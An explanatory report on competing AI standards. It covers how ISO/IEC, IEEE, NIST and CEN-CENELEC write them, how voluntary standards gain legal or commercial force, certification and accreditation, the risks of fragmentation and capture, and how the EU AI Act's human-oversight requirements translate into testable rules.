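# Competing AI standards and the risk of fragmented or captured safety rules

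## What a standard is and how a voluntary one comes to bind

An AI standard is a document that sets out requirements, guidance or test methods for artificial intelligence systems, or for the organisations that build and use them. International and European committees, government institutes, engineering associations, industry consortia and start-ups all write them. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, cites a Canadian database with 420 relevant standards and a British one with more than 500, although both totals include older documents on data, privacy and cybersecurity. The growing number of standards has raised a worry about fragmentation, in which several standards set differing or conflicting requirements for the same matter. It has also increased an older worry about capture, in which the companies a rule binds steer its content away from the public interest and towards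 their own.

Fragmented or captured standards would matter little if compliance stayed optional. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on product rules, defines a "standard" as a document from a recognised body, for common and repeated use, with which compliance is not mandatory. It calls mandatory rules "technical regulations". In everyday usage, "standard" can mean either. The American "standard" for child car seats is binding federal law, runs to more than 18,000 words, and specifies even the temperature (71 to 82 °C) at which testers must wash the child dummies' clothes. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) gives this example and contrasts it with the contest between the Blu-ray and HD DVD disc formats, where governments had little reason to get involved. AI standards started out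 closer to the disc formats but are moving towards binding rules like the one for car seats.

### Kinds of standard

The best-known AI standards come from two non-governmental bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work on AI through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. Its output falls into four broad kinds:

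- Terminology standards fix what words mean, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for "AI system" and related terms.
- Management-system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes. Under ISO/IEC 42001, for example, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions and respond to problems.
- Process standards describe a single activity, such as the impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42005.
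- Test-method standards fix how to measure something, as ISO/IEC 5259-2 does for the quality of data used in machine learning.

Terminology matters because definitions determine which technologies and responsibilities a law covers, as da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) points out in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*. Two countries that regulate the same risk under different definitions can unintentionally end up with incompatible rules.

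Auditors can't certify anyone against a document that contains only advice. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2010) had to explain this about ISO 26000, which gives guidance on social responsibility but contains no requirements. The same is true of ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management.

Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for their AI management systems, in some cases covering only part of their AI operations. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, these certificates confirm that a company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. They don't guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. A company with an exemplary process could record a serious risk, decide to accept it and keep its certificate.

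### Writers, certifiers, accreditors and regulators

ISO writes standards but issues no certificates, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is always wrong. It also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements, and private certification bodies sell that service. Keeping the two jobs separate is sensible because an organisation that sold certificates against its own standards would earn more if more companies passed, which would give it a motive to write requirements that most could meet.

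The temptation then passes to the certifiers, because their clients choose them (ISO advises companies to compare several). The safeguard is accreditation, in which another body, usually a national one, confirms that the certifier is competent. Certifiers also have their own standards to meet: ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems in general and, since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 for those who audit AI management. But ISO lets each certifier decide whether to seek accreditation, and says that an unaccredited one is not necessarily disreputable. A buyer who sees a certificate therefore has to check who issued it and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer.

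Accredited certification is still new in AI. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026. BSI audits companies against this international standard and, as Britain's national standards body, also appoints British experts to help write such standards.

Regulators enforce the law, and a certificate counts with them only as far as the law or their own judgement gives it weight.

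### Routes to legal and commercial force

Legislators can cite a standard in law, and the effect depends on the wording. The American workplace-safety agency often refers to ANSI standards in its rules and often updates the law when a new edition appears. European legislators prefer a softer form. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written at the European Commission's request) gains a presumption of conformity once the Commission has recognised that standard. A company may prove compliance some other way, but this is probably expensive because it has to build and defend its own argument. Some American state legislators have also named voluntary frameworks in their statutes.

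Buyers can make a voluntary standard binding without legislation. If a government department or a bank writes "certified to ISO/IEC 42001" into a contract, every supplier who wants the work has to comply. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) urges governments to buy this way instead of writing their own technical requirements. ICC is a business lobby whose members would rather meet one international standard than many national specifications, but its description of the mechanism is sound. CEPA found the same effect in private sales, where corporate customers nervous about AI take the certificate as evidence of outside review.

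Insurers with little claims history need another way to tell which clients are careful, so they could also make a certificate a condition of cover or charge certified clients a lower premium. It is hard to establish how often insurers do this for AI, so this route deserves less weight than the others.

After something has gone wrong, a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs a measure of what a careful company does, and a published standard is an obvious candidate. As the Ada Lovelace Institute explains, compliance can then help protect a company from liability. Compliance does not guarantee protection, however. In medical malpractice trials, the parties bring expert witnesses to establish what was reasonable in the particular case, and a hospital that followed the written standard can still lose. The Institute expects much the same for AI, where a company whose product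 met every standard could still be found to have discriminated.

The last route is trade law, which applies to governments. Article 2.4 of the WTO agreement requires states to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be "an ineffective or inappropriate means" of reaching a legitimate objective such as safety. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that pursues such an objective and follows the international standard is presumed, subject to rebuttal, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This makes it much easier for a country to copy the international standard for an AI product than to require a tougher test. If the tougher regulation may significantly affect trade, the country must notify other members, take their comments into account and justify the regulation on request.

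Da Fonseca Azevedo's conclusion that standards are voluntary in law but binding in fact goes a little far, because the agreement's preamble leaves each state free to protect health and safety at the level it considers appropriate. A government with a good reason and some patience can set stricter rules than the standard. But a government that departs from the standard has to explain why, and this gives whoever writes the international text real influence over states that took no part in writing it.

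Which standards count as international is one of two questions that remain unsettled for AI. In 2000, the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. ISO and IEC wrote their procedures to satisfy these principles, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards body ASTM, interprets the principles to mean that a standard is international because of the process that produced it rather than the name of the body that issued it. ASTM has an interest in that interpretation because it would put ASTM's documents on a par with ISO's.

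The other question is whether the agreement covers AI, since it applies to goods and excludes services. An insulin pump with AI inside is plainly a product, but hiring software that a company rents by the month over the internet is much harder to classify. WTO members have been notifying the committee of AI measures anyway. They also disagree about whether the agreement covers standards written by private entities.

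### Why AI is harder than plugs

Members of a committee that standardises a plug can measure it and agree on what they want from it, but it is uncertain whether they can do either with AI.

AI systems are hard to measure against a standard, partly because they change. A plug stays the same after it passes a test, but a provider may update an AI system twice in the next three months, and some systems keep changing in use. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2023 that even developers could not see the inner workings of some of their systems, which could behave unexpectedly after testing. Standard-writers have often responded by keeping their standards general. The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the American standards institute, names characteristics of trustworthy AI but no specific evaluation of them, and a European project on the same subject planned to offer only "example metrics".

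Better science would help with that, but it would not settle what people want. Everybody agrees that a machine guard should protect workers' fingers, and the argument is about how to test it. But definitions of "fair" conflict, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for jobs, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second are qualified. A perfect hiring tool picks exactly those 70 people, so it selects 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. If the tool must fill the same 70 places at equal selection rates, it has to take 35 people from each group, turning away 15 qualified people in the first and accepting 15 unqualified people in the second. No improvement in the software would let it both judge every applicant correctly and select the two groups at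 equal rates in this case.

Somebody has to choose, and one way is to set a number in a standard. American employment practice uses the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as suspect when it falls below 80% of the highest group's. The perfect tool above scores 40%. Such a threshold is still a value judgement when it appears in a technical document, and an engineer has no special authority to decide whether it should be 80% or 95%. Deciding what counts as "acceptable risk" is also a value judgement. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the European legislators gave no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, and doubt that standards will fill every such gap.

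### Human oversight of a hiring tool, from law to audit

The AI Act classes hiring software, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, as high-risk, although legislators have postponed some of the heaviest duties for such systems to 2027 and 2028. The company that develops the tool is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the tool so that people can "effectively" oversee it. These people must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

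Legislators have already made a substantive choice here by requiring awareness of automation bias, which is much less than requiring its prevention. They placed that duty on the provider, although the bias arises in the employer's workplace, where workload and training also affect it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division of duties fits the psychological research poorly. Article 26 does separately require the employer to assign oversight to competent people.

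The meaning of "effectively" is left to the next stage. JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (a copy cost from 105.20 euros). The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German national standards body DIN, names three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. In hiring, retrospective review might mean that a recruiter looks at a sample of rejections at the end of the month, after the posts have gone to others. With an alert, she sees only the cases that the software flags, so what she catches depends on what triggers a flag. Continuous monitoring could have a person check every ranking as it appears, but many employers bought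 the tool to avoid that cost. The committee in its text, or the provider afterwards, will determine how much protection applicants get when it chooses a category for hiring.

The draft also has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", next to one on awareness. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test. The committee would give a vague legal duty some force by keeping the clause as a firm requirement, but most providers will probably skip the test if it is only suggested. SC 42 is preparing a document on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42105, which DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists as guidance.

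An auditor, who may work for the provider or an outside firm, then checks the human oversight. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The first is a checklist, which an auditor could finish in an afternoon. It covers whether someone has told the recruiter about overtrust, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. The second is an experiment in which recruiters receive a set of rankings, some of them wrong, and the auditor counts how many errors they catch and correct. The Spanish AI agency's non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) includes a self-assessment questionnaire and, under awareness, a "forced error" measure, which suggests an idea similar to the experiment.

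The checklist and the experiment can produce opposite results for the same office. A recruiter with a training certificate and a working override button passes the checklist even if she has approved the last thousand rankings without changing one, but she might fail the experiment badly. The experiment also has limits. It needs people trained in empirical research, its results may not carry over to another employer, and somebody must still decide whether catching seven of ten planted errors is effective oversight. Errors can be hard to define, too. A planted mistake can be obvious, but in real hiring nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that for many oversight decisions the unbiased answer is difficult or impossible to identify.

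Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight arrangement could pass as compliant, and a company under audit can always explain afterwards why its oversight was the best possible. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that an auditor has a firmer basis for judgment than a training record.

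## How ISO/IEC, IEEE and NIST write AI standards

Auditors get a concrete test of human oversight only if the people who wrote the standard agreed on one, and the main standards bodies judge agreement in quite different ways. ISO and IEC count countries' votes. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in New York, counts the votes of individuals or organisations, depending on the project. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, invites comments from anyone and then decides for itself.

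| | SC 42 (ISO and IEC) | IEEE | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose | National standards bodies, committees, some outside organisations | An IEEE standards committee | NIST itself, Congress or the president |
| Who drafts | Experts whom the national bodies appoint | Volunteers, or representatives of organisations | NIST staff |
| Who votes | Countries, one vote each | Individuals or organisations, one vote each | Nobody |
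| What a draft needs | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 75% of ballots returned, 75% of votes in favour | Approval inside NIST |
| Who pays | National bodies and the experts' employers | Members, buyers of standards and the experts' employers | US taxpayers |
| Free to read | Mostly no | Much of the AI ethics series, few others | Yes |

### The members of SC 42

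ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. Its members are countries, and each country's national standards body casts one vote. Participating members must vote on every ballot and contribute to meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members, and SC 42 had published six standards. Membership has grown since, and iTeh Standards' catalogue page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42* lists 45 published standards.

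ANSI, the American national standards body, runs the secretariat, which prepares the drafts, handles the comments and nominates the chair. ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. The chair has no vote, and both he and the secretariat must set aside any national position.

Experts write ISO and IEC standards in working groups. Countries appoint them, but they serve in a personal capacity. ISO and IEC don't pay them, so in practice an expert needs an employer who will cover the time and travel. The national bodies pay for their own staff and, through their dues, for most of the cost of the Geneva offices.

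Each country settles its official position in a national "mirror committee". According to BIS, India's national standards body, Indian experts help write the working draft, and a committee called LITD 30 gives India's opinion from the next stage onwards. The private sector leads the American mirror committee, INCITS/AI. A British charity or an Indian trade union that wants to change a draft therefore usually has to start with its own national body.

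Outside organisations can also take part through liaison status. ISO lists 25 with the fuller kind, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and IEEE. They can comment, appoint experts and propose new standards, but they cannot vote. Applicants must be non-profit, and two-thirds of the participating members that vote must accept them. A single company can't get this status, but an industry association can.

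### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure for proposing a standard in the 21st edition of their Directives, the first to give both organisations a single set of rules. If India wanted a standard for testing whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice, its national body would fill in a form, attach a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. The participating members would then have 12 weeks to vote. The proposal would need two-thirds of the votes, not counting abstentions or any "no" given without a reason. In a committee of SC 42's size, at least five of the countries in favour would also have to promise experts, or the proposal would fail regardless of how many countries voted for it.

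The working group drafts until its members reach consensus. The secretariat then sends the draft to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comments, and this can happen several times. The chair can decide without a vote that the committee has reached consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether the objectors are important enough to count. If they are, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but sustained opposition isn't a veto. A country that disagrees can appeal. The chair can also skip the committee stage, although the Directives advise against this where it would endanger consensus.

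The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to every national body, including those that never joined SC 42. To pass, a draft needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against. A "no" counts only if it comes with technical comments. Because the second test includes votes from outside the committee, countries that took no part in writing the draft can change the result in either direction. For example, if 30 participating members vote and 21 approve, the draft passes the first test with 70% in favour but fails the second because the nine votes against are 30% of the total. If ten countries from outside the committee also vote in favour, the nine votes against are only 22.5% of the total, and the draft passes.

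A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and holds a final six-week vote with the same thresholds, after which nobody may change the technical content. The project has 36 months to reach that final vote and can be extended once, by up to a year. If it runs over, the Geneva office cancels it automatically. The committee must review a first edition within five years. These long intervals give the committee another reason to describe how to organise testing instead of naming tests that may soon be out of date.

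Committees can choose other types of document that are faster to publish. A Technical Specification skips the enquiry but still needs two-thirds of the votes. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority and can adopt a text that an outside organisation has already published. It expires after six years unless the committee converts it into something else. The Directives expressly permit competing Publicly Available Specifications on the same subject, as long as none conflicts with a full international standard, so ISO and IEC have accepted some fragmentation in their own catalogue in exchange for speed.

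### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It follows the same structure as ISO's older management-system standards for quality and information security. A company must decide which of its activities the management system covers, have top management adopt an AI policy, assess risks, respond to problems, audit itself and review the results. The requirement most specific to AI is to assess how the company's AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, reporting of concerns and information for users. The company may leave out a control if it explains why in writing.

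For the maker of a hiring tool, this means having a documented method for working out how the tool could harm applicants, a person responsible for that method, and a record showing that somebody used it. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no selection ratio like the four-fifths rule. The company sets its own objectives, and the auditor checks whether it pursues them. This approach differs so much from the AI Act's focus on products that Europe's committee is writing its own quality-management standard.

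Certification usually takes two visits. The auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. Later they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company must fix any serious failing before it gets a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year in between. The company chooses the scope, which may be all its AI work or a single product team, so a buyer has to read the scope statement to find out what the certificate covers.

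BSI was the first body accredited by UKAS, the UK's accreditation service, to certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, after a pilot in which UKAS assessed its technical capability and management system. BSI (2025) announced the accreditation on 17 November 2025, along with one from the Dutch accreditor, RvA, though the news is often dated to January 2026, when BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reported it. BSI's release, reprinted as *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, warned of a "wild west" of unaccredited audit firms. BSI competes with those firms and so has a commercial interest in the warning, but accreditation is indeed optional.

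A second British certifier, ISOQAR, had gained accreditation by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation for AI management* (2026). In the same month, BSI added an accreditation from the American body ANAB (BSI, 2026). ANSI, which owns ANAB, also runs the secretariat of the committee that wrote the standard. The two operations are separate and ANSI doesn't sell the certificates, but only a small group of institutions writes the standard and oversees its certification.

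### Individual and entity ballots at IEEE

An IEEE project begins when one of its standards committees files a request, which the IEEE Standards Board must approve. The project then follows either the individual or the entity method. Under the individual method, engineers, academics and anyone else with an interest join the working group representing only themselves, and normally earn a vote there by attending meetings. Under the entity method, the members are companies, universities and agencies, and each has one vote however many people it sends.

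When the working group finishes a draft, a separate group votes on it. Voters must either be members of IEEE's standards arm or pay a fee for the single ballot. At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, abstentions must stay below 30% of the ballots returned, and 75% of the remaining votes must be in favour. If 75 people in a group of 100 returned ballots and ten of them abstained, the draft would pass with 49 votes out of 65, which is fewer than half the people in the group. The working group must answer the comments of those who vote "no", and unresolved objections go back to all the voters, who may change their votes. Finally, the Standards Board checks that everybody followed the rules, without reassessing the technical content.

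Both individual and entity voting can distort the result. Under individual voting, a company with thirty interested engineers could supply thirty voters, while a small charity might struggle to find one. IEEE requires participants to declare their affiliation and forbids any one interest to dominate, but these rules help only if someone checks compliance. Entity voting gives Google and a ten-person start-up equal votes, but it excludes independent researchers and requires a membership fee that is harder for the start-up to afford.

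IEEE's main AI standards are numbered from 7000 upwards. IEEE 7000 (2021) describes how to build ethical concerns into a system's design. Designers ask the people the system will affect which values are at stake, rank those values, and turn them into traceable design requirements. The standard leaves the choice of values to the organisation. IEEE 7001 (2021) is more measurable. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several audiences, including users, accident investigators and lawyers, so the buyer of a delivery robot can demand a particular level for investigators and check whether the robot reaches it. Other standards in the series cover algorithmic bias (7003), fail-safe design (7009) and software that imitates empathy (7014).

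ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. The same text now appears in two catalogues under different numbers, which raises the count of AI standards but adds no new requirements. The IEEE version is easier to get, because IEEE has made much of its 7000 series free since 2023, while ISO sells most of its standards.

IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, covers AI products and services, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers organisations. IEEE-authorised assessors examine a system against criteria for accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. These criteria are separate from the 7000 standards, so a CertifAIEd mark doesn't show that a product complies with IEEE 7001. IEEE owns the criteria and the mark, and it chooses the assessors. ISO doesn't certify, so IEEE's approach requires more trust in the standards body. But a buyer considering a particular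 hiring tool learns more from an assessment of that tool than from an audit of the company that makes it.

### NIST's framework and the agency's missing vote

NIST has no members and holds no ballots, so critics of a draft can comment on it but cannot vote against it. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency developed the framework, released on 26 January 2023, through a public request for information, several drafts and a series of workshops. NIST calls this process consensus-driven, but its own staff judged what the consensus was.

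NIST's framework organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A bank buying a model to score loan applications would use "govern" to decide who answers for the model and how much risk to accept, and "map" to work out who could be harmed and how the model fits with its other systems. Under "measure" it would test, for instance, whether the model rejects one group more often, and under "manage" it would act on the results, withdrawing the model if necessary. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026) lists the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI that apply across all four headings: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair with harmful bias managed.

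The bank still decides how much risk is too much. NIST issues no certificate, and according to the same guide, no financial regulator has adopted the framework as a rule. The framework is influential because it is free, American and adaptable. NIST extended it with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for critical infrastructure in April 2026.

NIST also drafts text for the standards bodies that vote. It started its "zero drafts" project in March 2025 in response to complaints that AI standards take too long and involve too few kinds of expert. NIST staff gather comments, write a thorough draft, and submit it to a standards body as the starting point for a formal project. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST offered four topics and took up two: public documentation of datasets and models, and testing and evaluation. For testing and evaluation, NIST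 plans a general framework and will not focus on specific methods.

The documentation draft came out in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. According to Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, NIST will send the final version to INCITS/AI, which may propose it to SC 42, whose members may accept it. If they do, the usual votes will decide the outcome, and NIST will be "just one voice among many". In its *Extended Outline* (2025), NIST likewise expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor.

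Whoever writes the first draft of a standard decides what the others argue about. NIST's original topic could have included whole AI systems, but NIST narrowed it to datasets and models because it considers system-level documentation less mature. The draft therefore excludes the filters that check a chatbot's answers before a user sees them, although these may be a large part of what keeps the chatbot safe. Amironesei and Dunietz invite objections to the narrower scope. But once SC 42 has accepted a project, the Directives require a two-thirds vote to expand its scope, so a simple majority of countries could not reverse a choice made by a few officials.

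### New instructions from Washington

NIST is a government agency, so the White House can direct its work however widely it consults. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that directed NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. According to *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a guide for risk managers, the framework's four functions remain intact. It remains unclear what will happen to fairness, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. An editor could delete a few words and keep the advice on testing for bias, or could treat the whole characteristic as a reference to equity and remove it.

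The revision has been slow. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, an online overview, found no new draft as of April 2026, and the financial-services guide was still based on version 1.0 in October. Companies that built their programmes on the 2023 text can continue with them for now.

The US AI Safety Institute, a testing unit that the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In February 2026 CAISI launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as sending email or making purchases with little supervision. The online overview describes it as the first American government programme to make agents secure and able to work with one another. Agents from different companies increasingly have to interact, so early standards could matter a good deal.

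President Trump then issued an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA hurried to comply. NIST's AI topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) and was last modified on 30 September 2026. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). SC 42's standards still use the term "AI system", as does the documentation draft that NIST published in July. The new label changes no requirement by itself, but American officials now have one term for their own documents and another for the international ones they help to write.

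Control of the centre has moved as well. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. The report also said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited two White House officials to help run the centre. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), said that the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

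This is political control rather than capture, because the instructions come from an elected government and not from the AI companies. The White House controls the testing centre more directly than the rest of NIST's AI work. The framework comes from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and a zero draft leaves the agency's control once a private committee takes it up. The testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), so the committees now trying to write test methods for AI have to work without its results.

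## How European standards put the AI Act into technical terms

European AI standards also begin with government instructions, but these are public and arrive before the drafting is finished. The European Commission tells CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, which parts of the AI Act need standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the text, and the Commission then decides whether to give it legal effect. By late October 2026, more than three years after the Commission's first request, only one standard had completed this process.

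### What the Commission asked for

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 10, for example, requires training data to be "sufficiently representative" without explaining how to measure that. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply such details by April 2025. Legislators did not finish the Act until mid-2024, so the two organisations spent the first year working on standards for a law that could still change.

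On 23 June 2025 the European Commission replaced its 2023 standardisation request with one that matched the final law. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), keeps the scope of the earlier one, with ten areas of work that support Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act.

| Article | Subject | Main standards planned |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 |
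| 10 | Data and data governance | One standard on datasets, one on bias |
| 12 | Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Part of the prEN 18229 series |
| 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2, plus standards on computer vision and language processing |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |
| 17 | Quality management | EN 18286 |
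| 43 | Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 |

A draft standard is labelled "prEN" and becomes an "EN" when adopted. Article 11, on technical documentation, has no standard of its own; under the request, drafters are to cover it in the other standards, particularly the one on quality management. ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards institute, lists several of these drafts and some work outside the ten areas, such as a report on assessing the impact of AI on fundamental rights.

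The request requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", so that an auditor has something to check. It is less strict about accuracy. Each provider selects and declares its own measures, and the standard has to offer specific ones only "where justified". The drafters must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily research that is still experimental. The committee can therefore justify leaving out tests that researchers are still developing. For example, Langer and colleagues want harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, but a drafter who disagrees can cite that definition.

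Drafters may reuse ISO and IEC text only if it fits the Act's purpose and definitions. The European Commission says ISO/IEC 42001 does not meet this condition.

None of this work covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini. The Commission has not yet requested standards for them, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026. The Commission instead points providers of these models to a code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

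### From draft to presumption

JTC 21 dates from June 2021, and the Danish national standards body runs its secretariat. Experts join through their national standards bodies and divide into working groups, which circulate drafts and try to resolve the comments, a process that can take a long time. In December 2025 the group writing the risk-management standard was still finishing its review of more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat for the newsletter, which covers the committee's work.

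The Commission has a good deal of influence over the standards, though it does not draft them. Its officials attend the meetings as "European Counsellors" and can warn the experts early when a text strays from the Act. In November 2025 the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested standard before the public saw it. It had already reviewed the cybersecurity draft and found that it needed several improvements to qualify as a harmonised standard, so the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite.

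The next stage is the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies put the draft out for comment and then vote on it. Anybody in a member country can comment, even if they don't belong to the national body, although some countries close their consultations earlier than others. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue record for EN 18286, lists member bodies in 34 countries, seven of which are outside the EU, including Britain and Türkiye.

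The committee normally revises the text in response to the comments and sends it back to the national bodies for a second vote, called the formal vote. CEN does not allow technical changes after the vote that approves a draft.

At this point CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard, but it has no special legal effect yet. The Commission first checks it against the Act. If satisfied, the Commission adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Journal does not include the standard's text.

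This citation creates the presumption of conformity, which moves the burden of proof. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool has followed a cited standard on human oversight, but a regulator suspects that recruiters cannot effectively oversee the tool. The regulator has to show that the tool falls short of the Act. If the maker had not followed the standard, it would have to show that its own approach met the Act's requirements. The regulator may still win, but most companies would much rather have the presumption than go without it.

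The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard therefore has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists any gaps. Under the request, a clause that only refers to another standard does not count as coverage. This matters because the drafts refer to one another. In June 2025, for example, the datasets draft referred to the cybersecurity draft on poisoned data, meaning data tampered with to corrupt a system. A provider that followed only the datasets standard would probably gain no presumption on that point.

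JTC 21 has set up a group to look for such gaps, as well as overlaps and inconsistent terms, across its working groups. It is also preparing a guide to how the standards fit together. CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes the guide as purely informative, with no requirements and no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Two missed deadlines

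In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned the Commission of significant delays, and they missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards. The June 2025 request set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away, and they missed that deadline as well.

JTC 21's secretariat seems to have understood the new deadline to be August 2026. It gave that date in a September 2025 presentation to EU governments, published as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), but the request clearly sets the deadline in 2025. August 2026 would have been more realistic, but the high-risk duties were due to start then, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards.

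Commission officials blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise, while the secretariat pointed to the novelty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and the large number of experts who had joined without having drafted a standard before. These explanations are compatible. About 200 people registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, but a committee that size can still lack people who know how to write a testable requirement for AI.

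JTC 21 had also increased its own workload. In September 2024, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC. Working alone made it easier to follow the Act closely, but the European experts had to do all the work themselves.

### The October 2025 shortcuts

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their standards work, stepped in that autumn. On 30 September they stopped registering new AI proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14 to 16 October they went further, with a package of measures meant to deliver the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes both parts of it:

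- JTC 21 would set up a small group of experts already active in the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
- A draft that passed its enquiry vote could go straight to publication without a formal vote.

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members objected, warning that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps would weaken consensus, the core principle of standard-writing, and could have serious unintended consequences. The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was hardest to reach and a small group would therefore have the most to decide.

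CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said the small group's drafts would return to the working groups "for information and final comments" and the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair also drew up a plan for carrying out the decisions, which took the experts' concerns into account.

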